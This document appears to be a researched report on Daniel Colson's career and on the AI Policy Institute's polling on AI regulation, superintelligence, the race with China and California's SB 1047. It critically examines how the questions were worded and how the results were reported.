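# Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute: background and public statements

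## Companies and research before 2023

Daniel Colson is the founder and executive director of the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US research organisation that polls voters about artificial intelligence and publishes policy proposals. He also founded and runs the AI Policy Network (AIPN), a separate non-profit that lobbies the federal government on advanced AI. Before AIPI began in August 2023, Colson started companies in digital currency and recruitment and spent much of his time researching institutions and war.

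Colson and his organisations use three terms that are easily confused. *Frontier AI* means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The differences matter for policy because companies already run frontier AI systems, while nobody has yet built superintelligence. AIPN focuses mostly on AGI and superintelligence. Jeffrey Starr, in *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, an appeal for donations, described its aim as preparing the country for systems "on the path to AGI and beyond", with much of the effort going into the risk that humanity loses control of them.

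Most public information about Colson's earlier career comes from short, unsigned biographies on his own organisations' pages. The fullest is in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the press release that announced the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in 2023. Independent sources cover the background better than Colson's own part in it.

### Reserve

Colson co-founded Reserve, a financial technology company, in 2017. The date comes from a surviving copy of *Our Mission*, an older page on the AI Policy Institute's website. Reserve aimed to offer financial services in places where inflation is high and people lack basic banking.

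In *Introducing the Reserve Index Protocol* (2024), Nevin Freeman, Reserve's chief executive in its early years, described inflation as a problem of fairness. Someone who works and saves in a currency that then loses 10% of its value gets back 10% less than they gave to others. In Venezuela, where prices rose far faster than that, savings in bolivars could shrink to almost nothing. People can protect their savings better by holding dollars, but they need either a bank that offers dollar accounts or banknotes and somewhere safe to keep them.

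Cryptocurrency seemed to offer a way around the banks, because people can hold it on a phone and send it directly to each other. But in CryptoFest's first-person profile *Nevin Freeman*, Freeman argued that Bitcoin's supply is too limited for its price to stay steady as more people adopt it. Shopkeepers don't want to accept money that could lose half its value in a day, and customers are reluctant to spend it if it could rise by half. Reserve's solution was a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep a fixed value. Coinspeaker's *Big-name Investors Coinbase and Peter Thiel Back New Stable Token ‘Reserve’* gave the target as one US dollar per coin.

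According to Caleb & Brown's *Interview with Nevin Freeman, CEO of San Francisco-based stablecoin firm Reserve*, Reserve's software was to control the supply of coins. Such systems usually keep a coin's price near $1 by issuing coins and buying them back. If demand pushes the price up to $1.02, the system sells new coins for assets, and the extra supply brings the price down. If the price slips to $0.98, the system spends some of those assets on buying coins back and retires them, and the smaller supply raises the price again. Buying coins back is the harder part, because it works only while there are assets left to spend.

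Some rival designs held few assets and relied on future fees or growth to support the coin. Freeman thought this was unsustainable, and in CryptoSlate's *Reserve’s “Trustless, Worldwide” Stable Coin [INTERVIEW]* he called it "a sort of much more complicated version of a bubble", since everyone wants to buy while the price is rising and nobody does once it falls. His criticism was fair, and the collapse of TerraUSD in May 2022 supported it. TerraUSD was a large stablecoin that depended on demand for a sister token.

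Freeman proposed instead to hold more than a dollar of assets for every coin, and to spread the holdings across Ether (the currency of the Ethereum network), gold-backed cryptocurrencies, and TUSD, another dollar stablecoin. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 million coins and $120 million of assets, a quarter of them in Ether. If Ether loses 40% of its price, the assets fall by $12 million to $108 million, and holders can still redeem every coin for a dollar. If the assets had been worth exactly $100 million, the same fall would have left $90 million, and the last people to cash in would have received nothing. That risk gives everyone a reason to cash in at the first bad news. Spreading the holdings helps much less if they all fall together, as cryptocurrencies often do.

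Reserve's first coin was simpler than this. Consensys' *Reserve Protocol*, a review from before the full system went live, described it as a bundle of tokens, each backed by ordinary dollars. Such a coin is safe from swings in the price of Ether, but it depends on the companies that issue those tokens and the banks that hold their dollars. That dependence is hard to reconcile with Freeman's promise to remove any single point of failure. The full system was meant to let anyone assemble a stablecoin from a basket of tokens, with holders of a second Reserve token paid to insure it.

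Reserve's first funding was $5 million from more than 40 funds and individuals, including PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to CryptoSlate's 2018 article *Coinbase, Peter Thiel Back New ‘Reserve’ Stablecoin*. Colson's profile on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, mentions two backers, Thiel and Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI. At the time of the fundraising, Freeman told Coinspeaker that Reserve was working with "two heads of major startup incubators" but did not name them. Altman was then running the incubator Y Combinator, so Freeman's statement is consistent with the profile, though Freeman may have meant other people.

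Reserve reached the people it was meant for. Freeman says its dollar wallet in Venezuela had about 600,000 users and 26,000 merchants, who together made $5.7 billion of transactions, or roughly $9,500 per user over the life of the service. The transaction total measures turnover rather than savings, since the same dollar counts again each time it changes hands, and all the figures are the company's own. Even so, the service worked on a large scale. Reserve obtained a special licence from the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, but later closed the wallet. Freeman blamed local regulators and "Operation Chokepoint 2.0", the cryptocurrency industry's name for what it regards as a campaign by US regulators to make banks drop crypto companies.

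Freeman's stated purpose changed little while Colson moved on to other things. In a September 2022 interview quoted in IQ.wiki's *Nevin Freeman*, he said the short-term goal was to help people cope with high inflation through a coin tied to the dollar. He made much the same case to Kitco News (2023) a few months before AIPI launched. The longer-term goal was a currency backed by a broad portfolio of the world's assets, which people could turn to if the dollar failed.

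Colson's role at Reserve is unclear. Freeman recalled in the CryptoFest profile that he and a friend, Matt Elder, started the company, and IQ.wiki also lists the two as its founders. All of Colson's own biographies list him as a co-founder. These accounts need not conflict, since young companies often give that title to people who join in the first months. But none of the biographies describes his job or gives the date he left, so it would be a mistake to credit him with designing the coin or to hold him responsible for what happened to the wallet.

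### CampusPA and the research half of his career

Colson founded a second company, CampusPA, in 2020. AIPI described it in the launch release as a "personal assistant company" and on the older web page as a recruiter of executive assistants.

AIPI also said in its launch release that Colson had spent "the other half of his career" on research in theoretical sociology, history, military theory and catastrophic risk mitigation. It mentioned no university or research institute where he did this work. The most specific item is his help in writing Samo Burja's book *Great Founder Theory*, which AIPI called Burja's "seminal manuscript on sociology". According to the Foresight Institute's *Samo Burja*, Burja is the founder and president of Bismarck Analysis, a political risk consultancy in San Francisco.

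*Great Founder Theory* argues that a small number of exceptional people shape societies, chiefly by founding institutions and inventing new ways to organise people, which Burja calls social technologies. In his view, institutions that work well are rare, and they decay unless their founders pass on both the power and the skill to run them. Burja is the sole author, and "helped write" could mean anything from long conversations to editing, so the book is better evidence of Colson's intellectual circle than of his own opinions.

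Colson also did military research, which AIPI said in 2023 focused on how AI weapons affect military strategy and global political stability. A common worry in this field is that an army that relies more on software to find and choose targets can strike sooner, which pressures its opponents to do the same and leaves less time for anyone to notice a mistake or step back from a crisis. Colson had several articles forthcoming on the strategic implications of AIP, a "targeting and command product" from Palantir, the data-analysis company that Thiel also co-founded. AIPI added that AIP had been used in Ukraine for the previous year. This is probably imprecise, since Palantir announced AIP only in April 2023, when its earlier software was already in use there.

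When Colson launched AIPI, he presented himself as someone who had studied AI's dangers, although the danger he had studied most closely was war. He did not explain in the release why he had moved from companies to AI policy. His stated reason for launching AIPI was that AI would soon spread through daily life, and the public and policymakers needed an organization to supply them with polling, information and research.

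### How the biographies changed

By December 2026 most of this history had gone from the AIPI website.

| | Launch release, August 2023 | Older web page, undated | Website, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title at AIPI | Co-founder and executive director | Co-founder and executive director | Founder and executive director |
| Companies | Reserve, CampusPA | Reserve (2017), CampusPA (2020) | Reserve |
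| Research | AI weapons and strategy; sociology, history, military theory, catastrophic risk; *Great Founder Theory*; articles on Palantir | Autonomous weapons and strategy | None listed |
| Other post | None listed | None listed | Founder and executive director of AIPN |

The current page suggests that Colson is a financial technology founder who moved into AI policy, while the 2023 release suggested a researcher on war and institutions who had also started companies. The biography was probably shortened because his current job had become more important and few members of Congress need to know about a recruiting company. But the cuts removed the only parts that connected Colson to the study of AI before 2023.

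The change from "co-founder" to "founder" is harder to interpret. AIPI used both descriptions in its launch release, which calls Colson a co-founder in one paragraph and describes AIPI as a think tank "founded by Daniel Colson" in another. In March 2024, the podcast episode *Daniel Colson on the American Public's Perception of AI* still billed him as "Co-Founder and CEO". Manifund's *Support the AI Policy Institute for AGI preparedness polling and education*, a later appeal for donations that includes a 2026 budget, says he "founded and leads AIPI". The biographies do not name a second founder. The new title may reflect somebody's departure, or it may only correct wording that was imprecise from the start.

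AIPI changed the description of itself as well, and this seems to me the more telling revision.

On the older page, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was a "research and advocacy non-profit" that sought political solutions to potential catastrophic risks. On the current page, it is an "independent research organization" that advances public understanding of the most powerful AI systems, and the word "advocacy" now describes AIPN. US tax law offers a partial explanation for the change. AIPI is a 501(c)(3), a type of charity that may do only limited lobbying, and such charities often have a separate sister organisation to lobby. But arguing for a policy in public is not lobbying in the legal sense, so the law did not require AIPI to drop the word.

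The stated purpose of the polls shifted in the same direction. AIPI wrote on the older page that "demonstration of voter support is essential to building the political will" for effective policies, which makes a poll a way to influence politicians. AIPI now says that polling helps ensure that decisions about AI take account of the public's priorities and concerns.

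## The case made at the launch of the AI Policy Institute in 2023

Colson launched AIPI on 9 August 2023 with a poll. In the launch release, AIPI claimed that regulating AI was right "on the merits" and that politicians needed to do it to represent their voters. The poll bears mainly on the second claim, because voters can want a policy for bad reasons and a good policy can be unpopular.

### The July poll

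YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the AI Policy Institute from 18 to 21 July 2023. The institute reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, that 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, and that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The last figure was almost the same for Republicans (78%) and Democrats (75%). The margin of error was 3.3 percentage points, which accounts for chance in who was sampled but not for the effect of question wording.

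AIPI's release put the share of respondents who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% at the top and 86% in the list of findings. The 86% figure is correct. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that its author updated until early 2024, includes the individual answers.

| Question | Two strongest answers | "Somewhat" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
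| Could AI accidentally cause a catastrophic event? | 28% extremely likely, 25% very likely | 33% | 86% |
| Is AI a threat to the existence of the human race? | 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned | 33% | 76% |

Both totals include a third of respondents who chose the mildest affirmative answer. The existence question also measured concern, which is not quite the same as belief. Still, even without those who were "somewhat" concerned, a striking 43% were very or extremely concerned that AI threatens humanity.

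The 72% to 8% result has a different problem. AIPI seems to have combined numbers from two poll questions about speed. On one, after reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On the other, 72% wanted to slow development and deployment and 12% wanted to speed them up. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported 82% to 8% on launch day. The slip changes little, since large majorities favored slowing down on both questions.

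More importantly, neither result includes people who were content with the current pace. When the research firm Public First offered that option in March 2023, 39% chose it, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI minds, reported a similar pattern in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*: 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. So few Americans wanted AI development to speed up, but it is much less certain that nearly three-quarters wanted it to slow down.

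Another check is to compare several pollsters' results on the 2023 expert statement, which they quoted word for word. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In AIPI's poll, 70% agreed, compared with 59% and 55% in two polls from June. AIPI surveyed voters while the others surveyed adults in general, which may explain part of the gap. Earlier questions about AI's dangers may also explain some of it.

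### Colson's argument

Colson's quoted remarks in the launch release amount to an argument in four steps:

1. Dangerous AI development is not inevitable.
2. Nobody yet understands how the latest systems work or what their risks are.
3. Society therefore has to choose which risks to accept in exchange for progress.
4. Government should make that choice, by setting rules for developers.

In Colson's words, "Powerful and potentially harmful AI development is not an inevitability", because policymakers can decide which experiments are worth the risk. This is hard to deny within one country, since training the largest systems takes great numbers of specialised chips, and a government can therefore find the companies involved and put conditions on them. In AIPI's July poll, 56% supported regulating the supply chain for the chips and 18% opposed it.

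Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, had suggested that a pause might let China take the lead, as DailyAI's *The public would prefer slower AI development, poll reveals* (2023) noted. Colson replied in the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* that September that voters were concerned about AI's advance "but not about the U.S falling behind China". This doesn't answer Smith's objection, because what Americans fear has no bearing on whether China would stop. Colson could have given a better reply from the same poll, in which 73% wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, since that would at least slow China as well. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, a majority still expected somebody to build superhuman AI.

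Colson's claim about ignorance was fair. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, and in 2023 they could not reliably explain why a system gave a particular answer or predict what a larger one would do. But ignorance alone is no argument for caution, since people who don't know how dangerous a technology is also don't know how much they lose by delaying it. Colson also needed the unstated premise that mistakes from going too fast are harder to undo than mistakes from going too slowly. That is obviously true of human extinction but debatable for deepfakes or lost jobs.

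Matt O'Shaughnessy took the opposite view a month after the launch in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. He wrote that AI's risks and the policies to deal with them are often "more evolutionary than revolutionary". If so, regulators can learn from each failure and tighten the rules, as they have done with cars and medicines. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would still be able to learn from the first serious failure after it happened.

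The strongest part of Colson's argument is the claim that society should choose which risks to accept. A developer keeps most of the profit from a risky experiment while everyone else bears most of the danger, so the developer will tend to accept more risk than the public would. Colson accepted that progress involves some risk. He spoke of choosing "what risks we are willing to endure" for its sake, and that choice has to count the benefits too. In an April 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 49% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm, and 31% thought the reverse.

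It is less obvious that government should do the choosing. AIPI emphasized the public's distrust of tech executives, but the public distrusted the government nearly as much. In an Ipsos poll from June 2023, 83% did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly and 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate it. AIPI's respondents preferred government regulation to self-regulation by 57% to 18%, but many of them were probably choosing the option they distrusted less.

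Officials also share the ignorance that Colson complained of. One way round this is to require developers, who know the most about their systems, to prove them safe before releasing them. In a second set of results from the July poll, the AI Policy Institute reported that 65% of voters supported such a requirement and 11% opposed it, while 64% supported licences, safety evaluations and independent audits. Somebody in government would still have to judge the proof, and Colson did not explain in 2023 where that expertise would come from.

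### Turning opinion into policy

AIPI set out its plan for influence in the unsigned part of the launch release. It reasoned that politicians are "political actors" and so respond to voters. AIPI would measure what voters want and show the results to lawmakers and journalists. The polling would make AIPI known as an expert on AI policy, which would help it build relationships in Congress and recommend legislation. Politicians would then support limits on AI because it was in their own interest.

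The plan depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to voters when they judge politicians. AIPI understated the problem when it admitted in the same release that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, put the share of people who named AI as the most important political issue at under 1%. When Fox News asked voters about 16 issues that year, AI ranked 13th for concern.

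Low salience greatly weakens the incentive. Suppose that 72 of every 100 voters in a district want AI to slow down, but only one of them would change their vote over it. A representative who ignores the 72 loses one vote and may gain the goodwill of an industry that cares intensely about the issue.

AIPI tried to test the electoral claim directly in January 2024. Its *New Poll* found that 76% of 1,021 voters preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI, while 24% preferred one who would leave it alone. Colson called the numbers "a wake-up call for elected officials". But the question offered two candidates who differed only on AI, and real candidates also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration. The result therefore shows which position voters preferred but gives almost no indication of how much AI would affect their vote.

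Two points still favor the plan. First, AIPI attributed the low salience to the "moderate impacts" of AI so far, which implied that salience would rise as the technology spread, and 73% of the January respondents expected AI to matter more to them politically. By 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative-leaning research group, was finding Americans willing to vote against candidates over AI. Second, the parties have not yet taken sides on an issue that few people vote on, so a lawmaker can change position with little political risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw in the July results "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", which is useful information for a politician who is still undecided.

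AIPI's statement that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" raises a different problem. An organisation that wants to shape opinion, unlike one that only measures it, has a stake in its poll results. That stake can affect which questions it asks, which arguments it presents before a question, and which results it puts in the headline. Publishing a poll can itself move opinion, if people take a large majority as a sign that a view is respectable.

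The two aims conflicted most clearly over which dangers to discuss, because AIPI's priorities differed from the public's. AIPI said that it would concentrate on catastrophe and extinction, although much of the public debate was about jobs. Of seven risks in its own polling, the one that worried the most respondents (81%) was AI being used to hack their personal data. AI Impacts likewise found that people thought about misinformation, automation and surveillance more than about loss of control.

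AIPI's headlines sometimes went further than its data, too. Its *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* also claims in its title that voters "Say AI Risks Outweigh Benefits". This claim is based on the 71% who chose an answer that also favoured erring on the side of caution. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm could sensibly pick that answer because they favour caution.

However, AIPI hired an established pollster for its first surveys and published the full questions and answers, so outsiders can correct its figures. In the same September release, it also explained that it had simplified a question about open-sourcing AI models because few respondents would know that a model's "weights" are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Other pollsters' results point the same way. In an Axios and Harris poll (*Americans to business*, 2025), 77% wanted companies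 to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The direction of AIPI's findings is therefore trustworthy, but the exact percentages deserve more suspicion, and the wording of its questions came into dispute in 2024.

Advocates found the numbers useful, and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) was still citing the 72% and 82% figures in a memo nearly three years later.

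### Superintelligence

AIPI promised at its launch to advocate "guardrails and oversight on AI and the development of superintelligence". Guardrails are binding safety and security requirements on developers. The phrase implies that development would continue under supervision, and none of Colson's remarks quoted in the launch release calls for a ban.

A month later, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online for AIPI from 2 to 6 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. AIPI gave the results on superintelligence to the news site Vox, where Sigal Samuel reported them in *AI that's smarter than humans? Americans say a firm "no thank you."* Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* quotes the Vox article at length. Some 63% said that regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligent AI, according to Multiplatform.AI's *A recent poll reveals*, a summary of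 the Vox article. AIPI also tested several versions of the argument that it is better for America to have superintelligence than for its rivals to have it, and a majority rejected every version.

The Sentience Institute's survey, conducted independently of AIPI, supports the finding, with 63% also in favor of a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. But the same survey gives reason to doubt how firm such answers are. When asked whether they supported government regulation that slows AI, 71% said yes, but 37% said yes when asked whether they opposed it. The two figures add up to 108%, so some people will agree with whichever version they hear.

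Voters distinguished between kinds of ban. Only 24% in the Public First poll thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and 48% thought it was a bad one. Many people evidently wanted AI research to continue but to stop short of machines more capable than humans. This position is coherent but hard to write into law, because nobody knows in advance which research will produce superintelligence.

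Colson's comment on the September poll was milder than the 63% figure. He said voters were concerned about how powerful AI "can become", how quickly, and how many people have access to it. Those concerns are as consistent with strict regulation as with prohibition.

### The executive order and the EU AI Act

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Scientific American's *Biden’s Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start* explained that the order called for federal standards on AI safety and security, going beyond companies' earlier voluntary agreements. AIPI responded to the order by polling 1,132 registered voters, this time running the poll itself through the survey platform Lucid. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reported that 69% of voters supported the order and 15% opposed it, with 64% support among Republicans.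 The Republican figure is high for a Democratic president's order and is good evidence for Colson's claim that AI had not yet become a partisan issue. In the same poll, 75% of voters said the government should do more to regulate AI, 18% thought it had done enough, and 6% thought it had done too much.

The release is unsigned and includes no comment from Colson. He gave his view of the polling as a whole in *What the public really thinks about AI*, the 6 December 2023 episode of the POLITICO Tech podcast. He told the host, Steven Overly, that fear of AI's destructive potential was bipartisan and should spur regulators to act.

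Colson commented on the European Union's AI Act, a law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and requires testing of powerful general-purpose models. The AI Policy Institute polled 1,222 American adults about the Act on 13 December, days after European negotiators had reached a deal, and published the results in *Poll: Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US*. After reading a description of the Act, 48% thought the EU should pass it and 13% thought it should not. A larger share, 64%, wanted similar testing requirements in the United States, and the same share wanted the government to be able to shut down the riskiest AI research in an emergency.

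Colson said that Americans wanted policymakers to put up "yield and stop signs" instead of giving companies a green light. He added that the public "isn't convinced by what the tech companies have been selling". The domestic results support him more than the European one, since 39% of respondents took neither side on the Act even after AIPI had described it. The poll was also less precise than its size suggests. A simple random sample of 1,222 people has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, but AIPI reported 4.2, which is what a random sample of roughly 540 would give. Pollsters usually report a wider margin like this when they weight some respondents much more heavily than others to make the sample resemble the population.

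## A middle course between stopping AI and leaving it to industry, 2024

In July 2024 Colson told TIME magazine that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", but that "giving industry free rein is also seen as risky". People therefore wanted "some third way". When AIPI's polls offered one, which he described as "mitigated AI development with guardrails", they overwhelmingly chose it.

Colson began this statement with "What I perceive from the polling", so he was describing voters' opinions rather than his own. He came closer to a personal view in the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*. There he said the California legislature had a responsibility "to Californians, and to the world" to lead on AI policy, and to make sure experiments in the state "don't backfire and cause major harm". This is consistent with the third path, since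 he assumed the experiments would continue.

From 1 to 5 June 2024, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) showed 1,481 voters four approaches to AI, ranging from a pause to free development. It reported that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying the most advanced models before release, and that 24% preferred self-regulation. Those figures add up to 104%, so they can't be the shares of people who each picked one approach, although AIPI said the question "forced voters to choose". Moderate options also have an advantage in any list like this, because people who know little about a subject tend to avoid the extremes.

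Colson was less convincing on stopping AI. In AIPI's own 2023 polling, 49% supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" and 25% opposed it, according to AI Impacts. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults, found that 64% wanted an immediate pause until the technology was proven safe. That figure needs some caution because the institute is a campaign group. Still, it seems many voters would accept a pause if asked only about that, but prefer binding rules when those are also an option. If so, Colson was right about what voters liked best, but wrong that they had ruled out stopping AI.

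### Racing China

The statement to TIME accompanied an AIPI poll of 1,040 Americans from late June 2024, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. The poll was about the argument that regulation would give China the lead in AI. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" over "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" to be the first country with "extremely powerful AI".

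This question makes respondents choose between two stated positions, and the wording favors the careful one. Few people would say they oppose being careful, and that option also promised to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The only benefit of the fast option was being first to get "extremely powerful AI", which may sound to many people more like a threat than a benefit. Neither option mentioned what might happen if China got there first. If AIPI had instead offered "keeping America ahead of China, with safety testing" against "slowing American companies down while China catches up", many of the same people would probably have chosen the first without changing their views.

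A second question in the poll shows how much the answers depended on the options offered. Half of the respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements", while 23% wanted to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. This time the option to race included a clear benefit, and support for caution was 25 points lower. But the cautious option was also much more drastic than guardrails. Its 50% support is striking because preventing every country from building powerful AI is closer to a ban than to a middle course.

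In the clearest result, 63% of respondents thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14% disagreed. Support for a ban was higher among Republicans (73%) than Democrats (59%).

Other pollsters have asked how much Americans want their country to lead in AI, and their results seem at first to count against Colson. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of 2,000 respondents rated US leadership 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 72% gave it at least 6. RAND's researchers concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a race the country must win. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reported that 79% of respondents to a 2025 Gallup survey thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries.

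In the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults called US leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. In all three surveys, about three-quarters of the public want the US to lead, and in RAND's and Pew's roughly four in ten feel strongly about it. Pew also found a party gap, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats calling US leadership extremely or very important, while AIPI's question on speed showed no such gap.

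RAND went further than its evidence allows, because its respondents did not have to give anything up for leadership. When Gallup asked about a trade-off, some 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted speed even if that meant fewer rules. Since 79% of the same sample wanted the US to be ahead, at least 59% must have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is concerned with keeping America ahead in technology and had no obvious reason to want a result in favor of caution. The survey therefore supports Colson's reading better than AIPI's own poll does.

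The two views are consistent, because leadership is a goal and safety rules limit how to pursue it. Some policies serve both. An export ban and better protection against theft each hold back a rival without speeding anyone up, and 80% of voters supported better protection against theft in AIPI's early June poll.

The two aims conflict only if the rules would make America lose its lead. Gallup asked people whether they would accept slower development, not whether they would accept the US falling to second place. A voter who believes the US can safely slow down may change their mind if a Chinese company releases a better model.

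### Congress, agencies and the Supreme Court

A middle course requires someone to write and enforce rules. Colson told TIME that "Congress is so slow to act" that there was much interest in delegating authority to existing agencies or to a new one, which would make government more responsive. He presented this as an observation about Washington, but delegation could also help rules keep up with the technology. AI companies release new models every few months, so a statute that lists specific tests could be out of date before it takes effect. An agency can revise its rules without another vote in Congress.

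Colson added that a recent Supreme Court ruling "definitely makes that harder". He almost certainly meant *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, decided on 28 June 2024. The court ended *Chevron* deference, a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

Suppose an old law lets an agency regulate "hazardous products", and the agency decides that this covers an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Before the ruling, a judge who found the law unclear would probably have let a reasonable decision stand. Now the judge must decide whether "products" includes software, and could easily conclude that it doesn't. This was a serious problem for the Biden administration, which was encouraging agencies to regulate AI under powers they already had.

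The ruling does less damage to Colson's other option. Congress can still create an AI agency and explicitly authorize it to set safety standards for the most capable models, and courts will respect a clear grant of authority. But Congress would have to pass that law, and its slowness was the reason for turning to agencies in the first place.

### Open models, regulatory capture and jobs

Colson discussed several harder issues in the podcast episode *Shaping AI Policy To Safeguard Our Technological Future with Daniel Colson*, recorded after President Biden's executive order on AI. The episode notes list concerns about open-sourcing AI models and their potential for abuse, the risk of regulatory capture, AI's effect on jobs and the economy, and AI's challenge to humans' role "as the dominant thinkers". The notes indicate what worried him but don't give his positions or remedies.

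Guardrails are hard to apply to openly released models. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, fix a fault or switch the model off. Once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can download a copy and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing the weights also gives foreign adversaries access to the model, so a ban on exporting powerful models would achieve little unless it also covered open release.

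The opposing worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them in their own favor. A large developer can afford lawyers and auditors that a small one can't, so strict rules may protect it from competition. Restricting open models could make this worse, because many smaller firms and researchers build on them. In a September 2024 poll of Californians, 54% were more concerned about bad actors misusing AI, and 31% about power concentrating in Big Tech and closed models. That result favors Colson's side, though a person can reasonably worry about both.

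### SB 1047 and the wording of the polls

All of these questions came up in California's Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused such harm, or was about to, if the developer had neglected its precautions. The bill was a good example of the middle course because it would have let companies keep building larger models as long as they followed the rules.

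AIPI backed the bill with a series of polls. On 9 July 2024 it surveyed 1,000 Californians and found 59% in favor and 20% against. Colson said in AIPI's release that voters "from across the political spectrum" overwhelmingly backed policy to ensure AI safety, and that lawmakers should note "this decisive public mandate". The detailed results in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) show a comfortable lead for the bill, but hardly a mandate. Among Republicans, 44% supported it and 33% opposed it. Only 47% of all respondents wanted their representatives to vote for it, with 15% against and 38% unsure.

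In August, after Anthropic proposed amendments to the bill, Colson sided with the stricter version. He said in the AI Policy Institute's release that Californians "oppose Anthropic's attempts to water it down". AIPI reported that 69% wanted the bill to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% agreed with Anthropic that companies should be liable only afterwards. Liability also works in advance, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but the poll question makes Anthropic's idea sound like waiting for a disaster. The better objection to Anthropic's idea is that no company could pay for a real catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit might not deter it enough. Ten days after the poll, Wiener amended the bill and dropped a proposed state office for overseeing frontier models, which 56% of AIPI's respondents had wanted to keep.

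The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reported that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported SB 1047 and 46% opposed it. Before answering, respondents read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs, that the bill would require "small startup companies" to pay potentially tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that it might drive businesses out of the state. They read no argument in its favor. Wiener told The American Prospect that it was the most "manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". He had a point, since the bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and few small startups spend that much.

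AIPI's question was fairer, because it gave both sides. A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that it "at least attempts to present balanced arguments", though one could dispute which arguments AIPI had picked. In the question, supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents complained that supporters were "fear mongering" and would "needlessly create red tape". Opponents also got a substantive point about small and open-source developers, but the accusation of fear mongering made their case look weaker than it was.

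AIPI responded to the criticism in September with a new poll. Colson drafted the questions with an opponent, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The new questions left out the accusation of fear mongering. In them, opponents argued that the bill could centralise power in the industry and harm open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and even for safety research.

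| Poll of Californians, 2024 | Support bill | Oppose bill | Agree more with supporters' arguments | Agree more with opponents' arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 59% | 20% | 57% | 16% |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 65% | 25% | 70% | 16% |
| Chamber of Commerce, 9–12 August | 28% | 46% | Not reported | Not reported |
| AIPI with Ball, 13–14 September | 62% | 25% | 54% | 28% |

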